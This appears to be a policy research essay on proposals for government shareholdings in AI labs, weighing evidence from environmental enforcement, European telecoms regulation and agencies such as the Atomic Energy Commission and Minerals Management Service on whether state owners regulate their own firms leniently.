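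This doesn't show that OpenAI was buying permission. Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year before GPT-5.6, and the offer didn't prevent the delay. The talks were also still early, and any deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. Still, Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a "vested interest" when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI model. If the government had accepted the offer a few months earlier, Lutnick would have had that interest while deciding about GPT-5.6.

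Anthropic seems to have had no part in the plan. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Trump's announcement caught Anthropic off guard. A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that the company wasn't discussing equity with the administration, but Trump said he had discussed partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic did support spreading the gains from AI more widely. In a recent paper, it had proposed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt.

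Microsoft and Meta had also reportedly shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In late August, Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) still discussed the fund as a proposal. As of late 2026, it seems that no AI lab has handed over shares and Congress has not authorised a stake, but the administration has not publicly abandoned the idea.

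### How ownership could restrain a company

Sanders wanted the government to gain control as well as money. He argued that votes and board seats would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens and push for policies that help them". American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical analysis of both plans, quotes this passage.

Directors can ask for information that a regulator may never hear about, such as training plans, budgets and test results for unreleased models. They can object before a training run begins, and they can deal with a model that the company uses only internally, which a review before release would miss. The board can also replace a chief executive who keeps ignoring warnings, a power that few regulators have.

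Government directors may also weigh harm better than the private investors they replace. Suppose that delaying a model's launch would cost shareholders $10 billion and prevent an expected $30 billion of harm, of which the company would bear only $2 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. Directors who cared only about profit would launch the model. Government directors have reason to count the whole $30 billion and vote to wait, even if the public owned half the shares, because the government would have to treat the injured and answer to voters. A state shareholder can therefore be much more careful than a private one, though still less careful than a regulator with no shares.

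A shareholder in every lab could also slow a race between them. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to the others, but a shareholder with half of each could ask them all to pause together. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, considers such coordination a danger. It notes that American competition law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing firms, and argues that different officials on each board would still represent the same owner. It worries that innovation would slow. Someone who thinks the labs are moving recklessly might want that slowdown, though the $15 billion loss in the earlier example would discourage the owner from asking for it.

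All of this requires votes and directors who want safer models. Altman's 5 per cent would carry few votes, if any. In February 2026 the Department of War could not make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had held half of the company's votes, it might have been able to remove those limits through the board.

### Objections to a public stake

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked whether a government would hold back from enforcing safety rules that might make its own shares less valuable. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* pairs this question with a warning from the economist Adam Posen, of the Peterson Institute, that a stake in OpenAI would be "a step toward state capitalism". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a government that owns shares in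 a company might also hesitate to investigate it, make it liable for faulty products or break it up. Companies could see donating a small number of shares as an inexpensive way to protect themselves against all three.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had nearly the opposite fear. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned that nationalisation would fuse companies with the state and could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control. Adam Thierer objected in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that the government would gain greater control over a leading technology sector. Purser's fear and Sacks's could both come true if a government went easy on a company's safety tests while using its shares to influence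 what the company's chatbot told voters.

A reasonable reply to Purser is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so Washington has a larger claim on OpenAI's future taxable profits than a 5 per cent stake would give it. Yet few people think tax revenue makes safety inspectors lenient. But a tax claim gives a government less incentive to be lenient than shares do, because it has no market price and no manager whose reputation depends on it. It is also worth little while a company makes losses. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to a report in The Information that Lichtenberg cites.

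Those losses create another problem, because a company that depends on new investment could fail if a long safety delay frightened investors away. The state would then have to choose between easing the restriction, putting in more public money and letting its own shares become worthless. Kalash would rule out automatic rescues in advance, but a government might not keep that promise if its own departments relied on the company's models.

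As a remedy, Kalash proposes a passive fund separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and preferably no board seats. Independent regulators would enforce the same laws against every company. This arrangement would keep a fund manager from pressuring a safety tester, but a president who had promised voters a dividend could still pressure both. It would also give up the control that Sanders wanted.

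A government's control over a company doesn't have to match its financial stake. A golden share, for example, is a small holding with special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions. The American government took one in US Steel when it approved the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

| Design | State's financial stake | State's control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | 5 per cent | Voting rights not settled |
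| Sanders's bill | 50 per cent | Votes and board seats |
| Kalash's passive fund | Small | Limited votes or none |
| Golden share | Often 1 per cent or less | Veto over specified decisions |

Of these designs, a golden share with a veto limited to dangerous models would probably improve safety the most, because the government could stop a launch and lose almost nothing. But the veto would in effect be a regulatory power held under company law. Officials might use it without publishing their reasons, and a company might have less chance to appeal than it would against a regulator.

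### Owners in the Gulf, Indonesia and South Korea

Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain runs data centres and builds Arabic language models. Its chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is also the prime minister. A Saudi regulator that wanted to stop a Humain model would therefore be opposing a company chaired by the head of its own government. If the crown prince became worried about AI, he could halt the company immediately, but no official could easily make him do it.

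The Emirati arrangement involves more bodies. In 2024 the government created MGX, a $100 billion investment vehicle, with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. A separate body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, shapes the country's AI rules. But G42's chairman is also the national security adviser, so the same people may have the final say over both the investments and the rules.

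Indonesia's Danantara holds state companies with assets of nearly $1 trillion. Modern Diplomacy describes it as both owner and referee, because it invests in data centres and AI while exercising some former ministry powers. The column's argument is about this structure, and it gives no example of Danantara blocking a safety rule. The immediate danger also seems modest, because Sahabat-AI, the country's national language model, is adapted from Meta's Llama 3, which was far behind the frontier by 2026. Indonesians are more likely to need an independent regulator for privacy complaints and unreliable services.

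Other countries have separated the roles more. Brazil invests in AI through its development bank and has a separate data-protection authority. India has mostly given companies subsidies and computing time without taking shares, though Kalash mentions reports that it might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Under a similar bargain, the British fund has the right to invest in start-ups that use public supercomputers.

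South Korea planned to keep control of its national AI computing centre by owning 51 per cent of the company that would build it. Private partners would have supplied much of the money and run the machines as minority shareholders. Investors would not accept these terms, and two tenders failed to produce a viable bidder. In September 2025 the government offered private investors more than 70 per cent and dropped a disputed condition attached to the public shares. A group led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder and signed the agreements in May 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*.

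Public institutions put in 116 billion won of the initial 400 billion, or 29 per cent. Samsung SDS put in 120 billion, which made it the largest shareholder with 30 per cent. The centre should house 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028.

The state can no longer outvote its partners, so its influence depends on contracts that the parties have not published in full. Kim could not find out how many directors the public side appoints, which decisions need its consent or how much capacity the centre must reserve for universities and start-ups. It is also unclear whether the public shareholders could require the centre to suspend a customer whose training run looked dangerous. The science ministry could presumably use its powers under the AI law instead, but it also arranged the deal, and after two failed tenders it has good reason to keep the centre's investors happy.

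### The Chinese state as investor, regulator and buyer

China has used small shareholdings for longer than most governments. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, Cheng and Lim (2025) examine how the state invests in, regulates and buys from AI companies. They drew on company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts, policy documents and a few interviews. They concentrated on 15 "AI National Champions", companies the government chose to lead fields such as driverless cars and speech recognition.

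As of December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17 per cent of these companies, but ten had no state equity, and the surveillance company Hikvision, at 41.6 per cent, accounted for almost half of the total. Cheng and Lim list state equity in five companies in their table but count only three in their text, leaving out a 23.72 per cent holding in the facial-recognition company Yitu. Their figures generally cover parent companies, so they also exclude small stakes in subsidiaries. They list Alibaba Cloud and Tencent at zero, although a state fund has bought stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and of Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud's parent.

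The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, controls that fund. The fund's golden shares are often only 1 per cent of a company but can carry a veto over investments and senior appointments. This gives the regulator a great deal of influence with little money at risk, almost the reverse of what OpenAI offered Washington.

State investors also appoint directors. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Mobile agreed to buy 15 per cent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and obtained seats on its board and on a new strategy committee. He Jianfeng, who chairs a state investment company in Shenzhen and is its Communist Party secretary, sits on the strategy committee of the insurer Ping An. Companies also influence the state. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on a national political advisory body to propose policies favourable to driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested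 heavily.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the state steers companies without running them. Their documents are weaker evidence that the state steers companies than that it doesn't run them. Company records show that a state director sat on a committee, but not what the director argued there or whether the company would have decided differently without the director.

As a regulator, the Chinese state often relied on subsidies and selective enforcement. In 2022 the city of Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis, although China had no national law on who was liable for their accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Shaanxi province let the retailer JD.com test delivery drones before national regulators had formally approved them. Cheng and Lim attribute this leniency largely to local officials, whose careers benefit from attracting successful companies.

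The state was much stricter as a buyer. Its contracts with Yitu and Huawei required the companies to return government data and keep no copies. Huawei faced a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if it broke these terms. But the contracts protected the government's own information, so they aren't evidence that the state would be equally strict about dangers to other people.

Cheng and Lim did not set out to measure safety, and they didn't compare accident rates, test results or penalties. They warn that public documents can't reveal every channel of state influence. Their examples of lax enforcement involve Baidu and JD.com, but their table lists no state equity in either company, so the examples can't show that state shareholdings cause lax enforcement. Officials had enough reason to be lenient with both companies without owning shares in them. To find out whether state ownership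 weakens enforcement further, a researcher would have to compare how the same regulator treats similar breaches by companies with and without state shareholdings.

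## Do governments enforce rules less strictly against themselves?

The comparison missing from the Chinese evidence exists for other industries. In the United States, cities and federal agencies run power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same pollution and safety laws as private companies that do the same work. Many European governments kept shares in telephone and energy companies after creating regulators for them.

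### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) used records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets federal standards that it and the states enforce. It covered air pollution from 2000 to 2011 at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and drinking water from 2010 to 2013 at the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

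They then estimated how much ownership mattered among otherwise similar operators. They accounted for differences between states and years, an operator's size and recent record, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county. For water utilities, they also accounted for whether the water came from the ground or from rivers and lakes, which are easier to pollute.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones | Clearly more than chance? |
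|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules | 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29 per cent more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | 1 per cent less likely | No |
| Fine for an air violation | 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
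| Formal action for a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but fairly small in absolute terms. A public water utility would commit about one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Monitoring violations include taking too few water samples and reporting problems late. Konisky and Teodoro think these are a better sign of how well a utility is managed than health violations, because a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility. Monitoring violations also most closely resemble what could go wrong at a public supercomputer, where a busy operator might skip a check or leave a log incomplete.

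The evidence that regulators were more lenient towards public operators is thinner. It rests mainly on air pollution fines, which accompanied roughly 25 per cent of enforcement actions against private operators and 20 per cent of those against public ones. For water, the odds of formal action were about 22 per cent lower for public utilities, but the usual margin of error runs from 46 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher. Konisky and Teodoro argue that this result still counts because their records cover almost every utility of that size. Their argument is only partly convincing, because complete records rule out an unlucky sample, but officials made a limited number of decisions in those years and some could easily have gone the other way.

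Counting fines alone might hide lenient enforcement against public plants. Suppose 5 in every 100 private plants commit serious violations and regulators fine a quarter of those violators, or 1.25 per 100 plants. If 6 in every 100 public plants commit serious violations and regulators fine a fifth of those violators, that is 1.2 per 100 plants. The totals are almost equal, even though the public plants broke the rules more often and regulators fined a smaller share of the violators.

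Public facilities may also be older or have less money. Public hospitals often take patients whom others turn away, and a city may own a waterworks because no company wanted it. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for local poverty and, roughly, for the age of water systems, but not for a power plant's age or fuel or for an operator's budget. These differences could explain some of the extra violations at public facilities. They explain less well why those facilities are fined less often, though an official might reasonably prefer that a struggling hospital spend its money on a cleaner boiler than on a fine.

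The true gap may also be larger than the measured one, because officials who go easy on public operators may fail to record their violations. A 2011 federal audit found that states underreported drinking-water violations to the EPA, but it didn't find that they favoured any particular group.

Other comparisons are less clear. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution in the federal records, public operators still appeared to violate the rules more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to whether American water systems obeyed the rules. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's figures show several differences between public and private systems, broadly in line with their own findings.

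In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst (2001) reported that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act and made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of it. The two-thirds figure means little without knowing what share of all major facilities public bodies ran. Davies and Probst thought the available data were too poor for a full comparison of the public and private sectors.

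Konisky called the findings "pretty good evidence" but warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Most of the public operators belonged to cities or other local bodies, while the regulators were state and federal, so the study didn't measure what happens when a ministry polices itself. The gap between public and private operators appeared even with this separation. It might be wider where one minister is responsible for both the operator and the regulator, but the study can't confirm that, because its results on penalties were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro separated federal, state and local operators.

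### Why a fine works less well on a public body

Konisky and Teodoro explain the violations by comparing what it costs to obey a rule with what it costs to break it. Let K be the price of the equipment that a rule requires, q the chance of a penalty, F the size of the fine and L the business an operator loses when customers or investors hear of the violation. A company complies when

K < qF + L.

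A public manager must also persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes to pay for the equipment. If P is the cost of that struggle, the manager complies when

K + P < qF + L.

Suppose the equipment needed to comply with a rule costs $1 million. A company that would lose $500,000 of business by not complying, and would have a one-in-four chance of being fined, complies if the fine is above $2 million. Now suppose a public utility would lose only $100,000 of business and have a one-in-five chance of being fined, and its manager puts the political cost of complying at $300,000. The fine would have to be above $6 million. These figures are invented, but they show how several modest differences can together greatly increase the fine needed.

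A regulator may go easier on a public body because it depends on the service that body provides or sympathizes with fellow public servants. A public body is also more likely than a company to get a penalty overturned by appealing to politicians or the courts. Fining a public body also accomplishes less. A company's owners usually lose money when it is fined, but a city water department may pass the fine on, through water bills, to the people who drank the bad water. A fine can still hurt a manager who has to pay it from a fixed budget, but a manager who expects politicians to refill the budget has little to fear.

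Closing a public service is harder still. If a regulator shuts down a private company in a competitive market, its customers can switch to another, but a city can't do without its only water supply. Konisky and Teodoro give the example that the EPA could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting.

This last difficulty applies to only some public compute. Stopping one customer's training run is much easier than stopping a water supply, because someone else can use the chips. Switching off a model that a tax office uses to pay refunds would be more like stopping a water supply. The problem with fines would apply in both cases. If a British regulator fined the department that owns Isambard-AI, the money would move from one part of the Treasury's accounts to another, and researchers might get fewer computing hours.

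### State telephone companies and their rivals

The American operators mostly provided local services, and their owners weren't hoping for a profit, so European telecoms are a better test of a government's financial interest as a shareholder. When European Union countries opened their telephone markets, mostly in 1998, new companies had to pay the former monopoly whenever their customers called someone on its network. A high charge protected the former monopoly's profits. In many countries, the government still owned much of the former monopoly, while a national regulator could change the charge.

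Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected these charges for 15 countries from 1997 to 2003. They also scored each country's regulator out of 12 for formal independence. Regulators earned points for features such as having members with fixed terms, being funded by industry fees and not sharing duties with ministers. The average score was 6.45.

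Let S be the share of the company that the state owned, from 0 to 1, and I the regulator's score. In Edwards and Waverman's preferred estimate, state ownership raised the charge by

S × (2.62 − 0.344 × I)

eurocents a minute. With an average regulator, a company that the state owned completely could therefore charge its rivals about 0.4 eurocents more than a fully private one could. This was a large advantage, because the average charge was only 1.07 eurocents. One more point of independence removed most of it. In a simpler version of the analysis, removing most of it took two points. Where the state owned no shares, the regulator's independence made no detectable difference to the charge.

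That last result is the best evidence that ownership caused the problem. If independent regulators were simply better at their jobs, we would expect them to have set lower charges for private companies too.

The exact numbers are less reliable. For a regulator with a score of 10, the formula implies that a state-owned company would charge about 0.8 eurocents less than a private one, which is hard to believe when the average charge was barely above 1 eurocent. Edwards and Waverman had data for only 15 countries and had to estimate network costs from the share of people living in towns. They also worried that something unmeasured, such as a country's legal traditions, might influence both the charges and the regulator's score. To address this, they sorted the scores into three groups and used the groups instead, but any bias in the scores could easily have affected the groups too.

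Formal rules are also an imperfect measure of independence. Britain's regulator scored a mediocre 5.75, yet most experts considered it the most independent in the European Union. Johannes Bauer, using data on the same 15 countries for 2000 alone, also found higher charges where the state owned more of the company. Unlike Edwards and Waverman, he found no sign that independence helped, but they reasonably reply that 15 observations are too few to show much either way.

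The incentive to enforce rules less strictly may be strongest just before a government sells its shares in a company. Michael Beesley, an economist who advised on opening Britain's market, reportedly said that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization", because a government that wants a good price for a company has reason to protect it from competitors. A government that hoped to sell its shares in an AI developer after a stock-market listing would have a similar reason to delay an unwelcome safety ruling until after the sale.

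The telecoms results also fit the earlier prediction that a regulator with its own data centres would be too strict with rival ones. They don't show that state ownership weakens safety rules, because charging half a cent too much for a call doesn't endanger anyone, and officials might be more careful when lives are at risk. The favouritism was also unusually easy to detect because the European Commission published the charges every year in eurocents per minute, and there is no similar measure of how strict a decision about a dangerous model is.

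### What investors expected from new regulators

Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, used share prices to look for favouritism. They studied 88 European utilities listed on the stock market between 1994 and 2005, and compared each company's market value with the value recorded in its accounts. If a new independent regulator treated every company alike, its arrival shouldn't have raised the market value of partly state-owned companies more than that of the others.

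Two years after an independent regulator began overseeing energy and telecoms companies, those in which the state controlled at least 30 per cent were worth about 20 per cent more, relative to the value in their accounts, than privately controlled ones. After three years the gap was about 15 per cent. Bortolotti and colleagues suspected "reluctant regulation", in which a government creates a formally independent regulator but continues to influence it. Investors who expected this would pay more for shares in a company that the government wanted to help.

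To test this explanation, they divided the countries by how many other institutions could restrain the government. In countries with weaker restraints, such as Italy and Spain, companies with larger state holdings were worth less before an independent regulator was set up, but not afterwards. In countries with stronger restraints, such as Denmark and Germany, such companies were worth less even under an independent regulator. This fits the idea that governments interfered mainly where little could stop them.

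This evidence is indirect, however, because share prices reflect what investors believed, and Bortolotti and colleagues didn't examine any regulator's decisions. In the countries with weaker restraints, the estimated benefit of state ownership under a regulator was also too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that the old disadvantage disappeared is stronger than the evidence that an advantage replaced it.

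A more innocent explanation is that ministers had been making state companies charge low prices and employ too many people, and a regulator stopped them. Bortolotti and colleagues answer that ending that pressure should also have raised company values in countries with stronger restraints, and it didn't. That is a fair answer, but their results for those countries come from only 22 companies.

Edwards and Waverman's results give more reason for hope about independent regulators, perhaps because the two studies measured independence differently. Edwards and Waverman counted each regulator's protections, while Bortolotti and colleagues recorded only whether an independent regulator existed. A regulator that was independent in name but had few protections would count as independent in Bortolotti and colleagues' study and score badly in Edwards and Waverman's.

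Researchers could repeat the share-price test on AI companies if governments bought stakes in them and the companies listed their shares. If the announcement of a new safety regulator raised a state-backed lab's share price relative to its rivals', investors would presumably be expecting the regulator to favour it. They might be wrong, but they would have money at stake, and outsiders could use this method without seeing secret test results.

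### When one federal agency breaks another's rules

None of these studies isolates the case where the operator and the regulator belong to the same government. American lawyers and political scientists have argued about that case since the 1970s, mostly over federal agencies that pollute.

In *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay in the National Affairs archive, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked what happens when one agency has to change the behaviour of another. As Konisky and Teodoro summarise their argument, a public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, and can often win an exemption with little difficulty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation. Wilson and Rachal concluded that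 "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." People who wanted more regulation might therefore do better to leave day-to-day operations in private hands.

This prediction was based on a few cases and is probably too strong. The American public waterworks broke more rules than private ones, but they usually complied. Robert Durant, who studied the Authority's resistance to air and water rules in 1985, was more optimistic that government could eventually regulate itself.

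The law makes it harder to enforce rules against a federal agency than against a company. The EPA can take a company that ignores it to court, but it usually can't do the same to another federal agency, because courts decide disputes between opposing parties and two agencies under one president are legally on the same side. The Department of Justice stated in a legal opinion that no court had agreed to hear a dispute between two agencies whose heads the president could fire at will. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 2009 that such agencies were "subordinate parts of a single organization headed by one CEO", in a passage that Reason quotes. *The Manacled Octopus* (Tucker, 2005) describes the government's consistent position that the Constitution barred the EPA from suing other agencies under the Superfund law, which covers the clean-up of abandoned waste.

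States are outside the federal executive branch, so they could sue federal agencies, but for years they couldn't collect fines for past violations. Ohio sought $250,000 in penalties over the Energy Department's uranium plant at Fernald, under water and hazardous waste laws, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that Congress had not given up the federal government's immunity from such fines.

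Congress did so for waste less than six months later, in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table* lists the main changes. States can sue the federal government and collect fines, and the EPA must bring administrative actions against federal agencies in the same way as against anyone else. The EPA's actions don't need a court, so they avoid the rule against agencies suing each other. A single violation is enough for a fine, and an agency's employees can face criminal punishment although the agency itself can't, as the EPA explains in its guidance on the Act. The risk of prison gives an official a much stronger reason to comply than the risk of a fine on their department.

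The Act also deals with the problem of moving money between public budgets. States must generally spend what they collect from federal agencies on protecting the environment or enforcing environmental law, according to the statute's text in PocketLaw's *Application of federal, state and local law to federal facilities*. A fine therefore moves money from the polluting agency to spending that the agency's manager didn't choose.

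Even so, the Energy Department, which had the hardest problem, got special treatment. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-386* (1992) delayed fines for three years for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. After that, the department could still avoid them by following an approved plan. This was partly realistic, since the necessary treatment plants didn't exist and fines couldn't create them. But a private company with the same waste could not have counted on Congress to give it a similar exception. The Act also left the Supreme Court's ruling in place for water pollution.

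*Revisiting the October 1992 FFCA*, from FedCenter, a government website for federal facilities, credits the Federal Facility Compliance Act with better compliance. It reports that before 1992 federal sites had a poor record on hazardous waste and regulators could not fine them. The improvement is plausible, and it would mean that lenient treatment of public bodies is at least partly a choice that legislators can reverse. But comparing federal sites before and after the Act can't separate its effect from that of bigger clean-up budgets or changing attitudes. A better test would compare the improvement at federal sites with that at private ones over the same years.

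Nearly the same legal problem would arise with AI. The president can fire both the energy secretary and the commerce secretary, so if Commerce officials wanted to halt a training run at Argonne and the Energy Department refused, they probably couldn't take the dispute to court and would have to ask the White House to settle it. If a state tried to fine a federal laboratory under the state's own AI law, the immunity that defeated Ohio would probably protect the laboratory too, unless Congress waived it.

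### From water samples to training runs

Konisky and Teodoro could detect a modest difference because violations were common and they had about 49,000 yearly records of power plants and hospitals. No comparable data exist for public compute. Suppose that 5 per cent of private AI data centres and 6 per cent of public ones seriously broke a safety rule each year, the same proportional gap as for serious air violations. By a standard statistical calculation, a researcher would need about 8,000 yearly records of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 50 public and 50 private data centres, collecting that many records would take about 160 years.

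Violations would also be harder to detect. A laboratory can measure the lead in a glass of water and compare it with a legal limit. Whether a test finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen depends on who runs it, for how long and with what tools. A lenient official could choose a shorter test, and the violation might never enter the records.

A single violation could also do far more damage in AI than in water regulation, which might make enforcement either stricter or laxer. An official who would overlook a late water report might act quickly on a model that could help to start an epidemic, if only to avoid blame. But water regulators see contamination regularly and learn from it, while an AI regulator might go years without an accident and gradually come to accept its public operators' assurances. The environmental studies can't show which effect would be stronger, so their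 estimate of a 20 per cent gap in fines shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI.

Public AI operators may also differ from the public bodies in those studies. A national laboratory with new chips and hundreds of specialists is probably better able to comply than a small town with old pipes, and it has less excuse for failing to. But it may also have much better access to ministers than a town's water manager does.

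The monitoring violations suggest a more practical way to study the question. Overdue safety tests, missing usage logs and late incident reports would occur much more often than disasters, and an auditor could count them without judging how dangerous a model was. If public operators had to file the same reports as commercial clouds, outsiders could compare the two within a few years, including how often the regulator penalised each for the same lapse.

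## Agencies that promoted an industry and also policed its safety

The histories of four agencies show what statistics on fines can't, which is what happens inside an agency that has to help an industry grow and also keep it safe. Governments broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission, the US Minerals Management Service and Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The fourth agency, the US Department of Energy, still sets the nuclear safety rules for its own sites.

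### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the early 1950s the American government owned every reactor in the country and all the material that could fuel one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear power stations and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and licensing them. The AEC also made bombs, paid for reactor research and leased fuel to the companies, which could not own it until 1964.

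The conflict between promoting nuclear power and policing its safety became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away, the fuel can melt unless pumps quickly replace the water. As companies ordered bigger reactors in the 1960s, engineers could no longer assume that the surrounding building would hold melted fuel, so safety came to depend on the pumps. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe.

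The model was tiny and differed from a real reactor in important ways, so it didn't prove that the pumps would fail. But the AEC had little other experimental evidence. In June 1971 it issued interim standards without a public hearing and kept licensing plants. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, forced a hearing that opened in January 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of the most damaging doubts came from engineers at the AEC's own laboratories. The final rule of December 1973 tightened the standards modestly, for example by lowering the highest temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

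The AEC had so little evidence partly because its regulators didn't control the research money. They had to ask the reactor development division for safety experiments, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to building a new type of reactor. This fits the earlier prediction that a biased agency will do the most damage by not finding out how dangerous something is. However, Shaw may have sincerely believed that existing reactors were safe enough. The regulators also had too few staff for the large number of applications they were receiving, which would have hampered an independent body too.

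Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) without an accident forcing it to. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), a book about regulators with several missions, describes years of mounting allegations that the AEC's safety programmes weren't rigorous enough. The 1973 oil embargo gave politicians another motive, because President Nixon wanted a single agency for all energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nearly everything else to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so its staff no longer had to ask the officials promoting nuclear power for experiments.

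Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow. A presidential inquiry under John Kemeny blamed poor training and confusing control rooms, among other things. It also found traces of the old promotional attitude in the NRC. Congress had abolished the duty to promote nuclear power, but many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and their habits were slower to change. A 2024 law restored some of that duty by requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

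### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 because two older agencies had shared its work badly. One of them, the Geological Survey, was collecting royalties so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, according to Carrigan's 2012 thesis. The new service collected the money, leased the seabed to oil companies and enforced safety on their rigs. By 2010 it had handled over $210 billion in revenue, according to Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, quoted in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue 2010).

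On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 people and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find out why. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. Safer alternatives existed for all nine, and seven of the decisions had saved time. The Minerals Management Service had approved one of the nine, the decision to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

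The commission blamed the service's combined mandate, which required it by law to develop offshore oil quickly and also to protect people and the environment. Over many years, politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted faster permits pushed the service towards development. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said that the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

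But the commission also criticized problems that a regulator with only one job could have. The service's budget had stagnated or fallen for twenty years while deepwater production boomed, and the service lacked engineers who understood the new technology. Under several administrations, its officials tried to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry objected and the requirement came only in September 2010. When officials proposed that companies report more accidents, the White House budget office sided with companies that complained about the cost. An independent safety agency would probably have had to get its rules past the same office.

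Some of the scandal was simply misconduct. Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted lunches and hunting trips from the companies they inspected, and one explained that many of them had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers. Hogue sensibly distinguishes such personal conflicts of interest from conflicts between an agency's missions. The two may need different remedies, because reorganising an agency doesn't remove its inspectors' personal ties to the industry.

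On 19 May 2010, three days before Obama announced the inquiry, Salazar announced that he would divide the service into three parts. The revenue office split off that October, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later. The National Commission considered the plan a significant improvement but wanted a safety agency with more protection from political pressure, led by a director with a fixed term. Graham and his co-chairman complained that all the divisions of the service's immediate successor still reported to the same undersecretary. Boesch (2013), a member of the commission, told Congress that the department had carried out many of the commission's recommendations on conflicting incentives.

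On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* partly reversed the division by merging the leasing and safety bureaus, but left the revenue office separate. The order cites duplicated managers and computer systems, and says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the old service's organisation. That is a selective account of the National Commission's findings, because the commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes but also concluded that mixing the service's duties had weakened it and made it easier for outsiders to influence.

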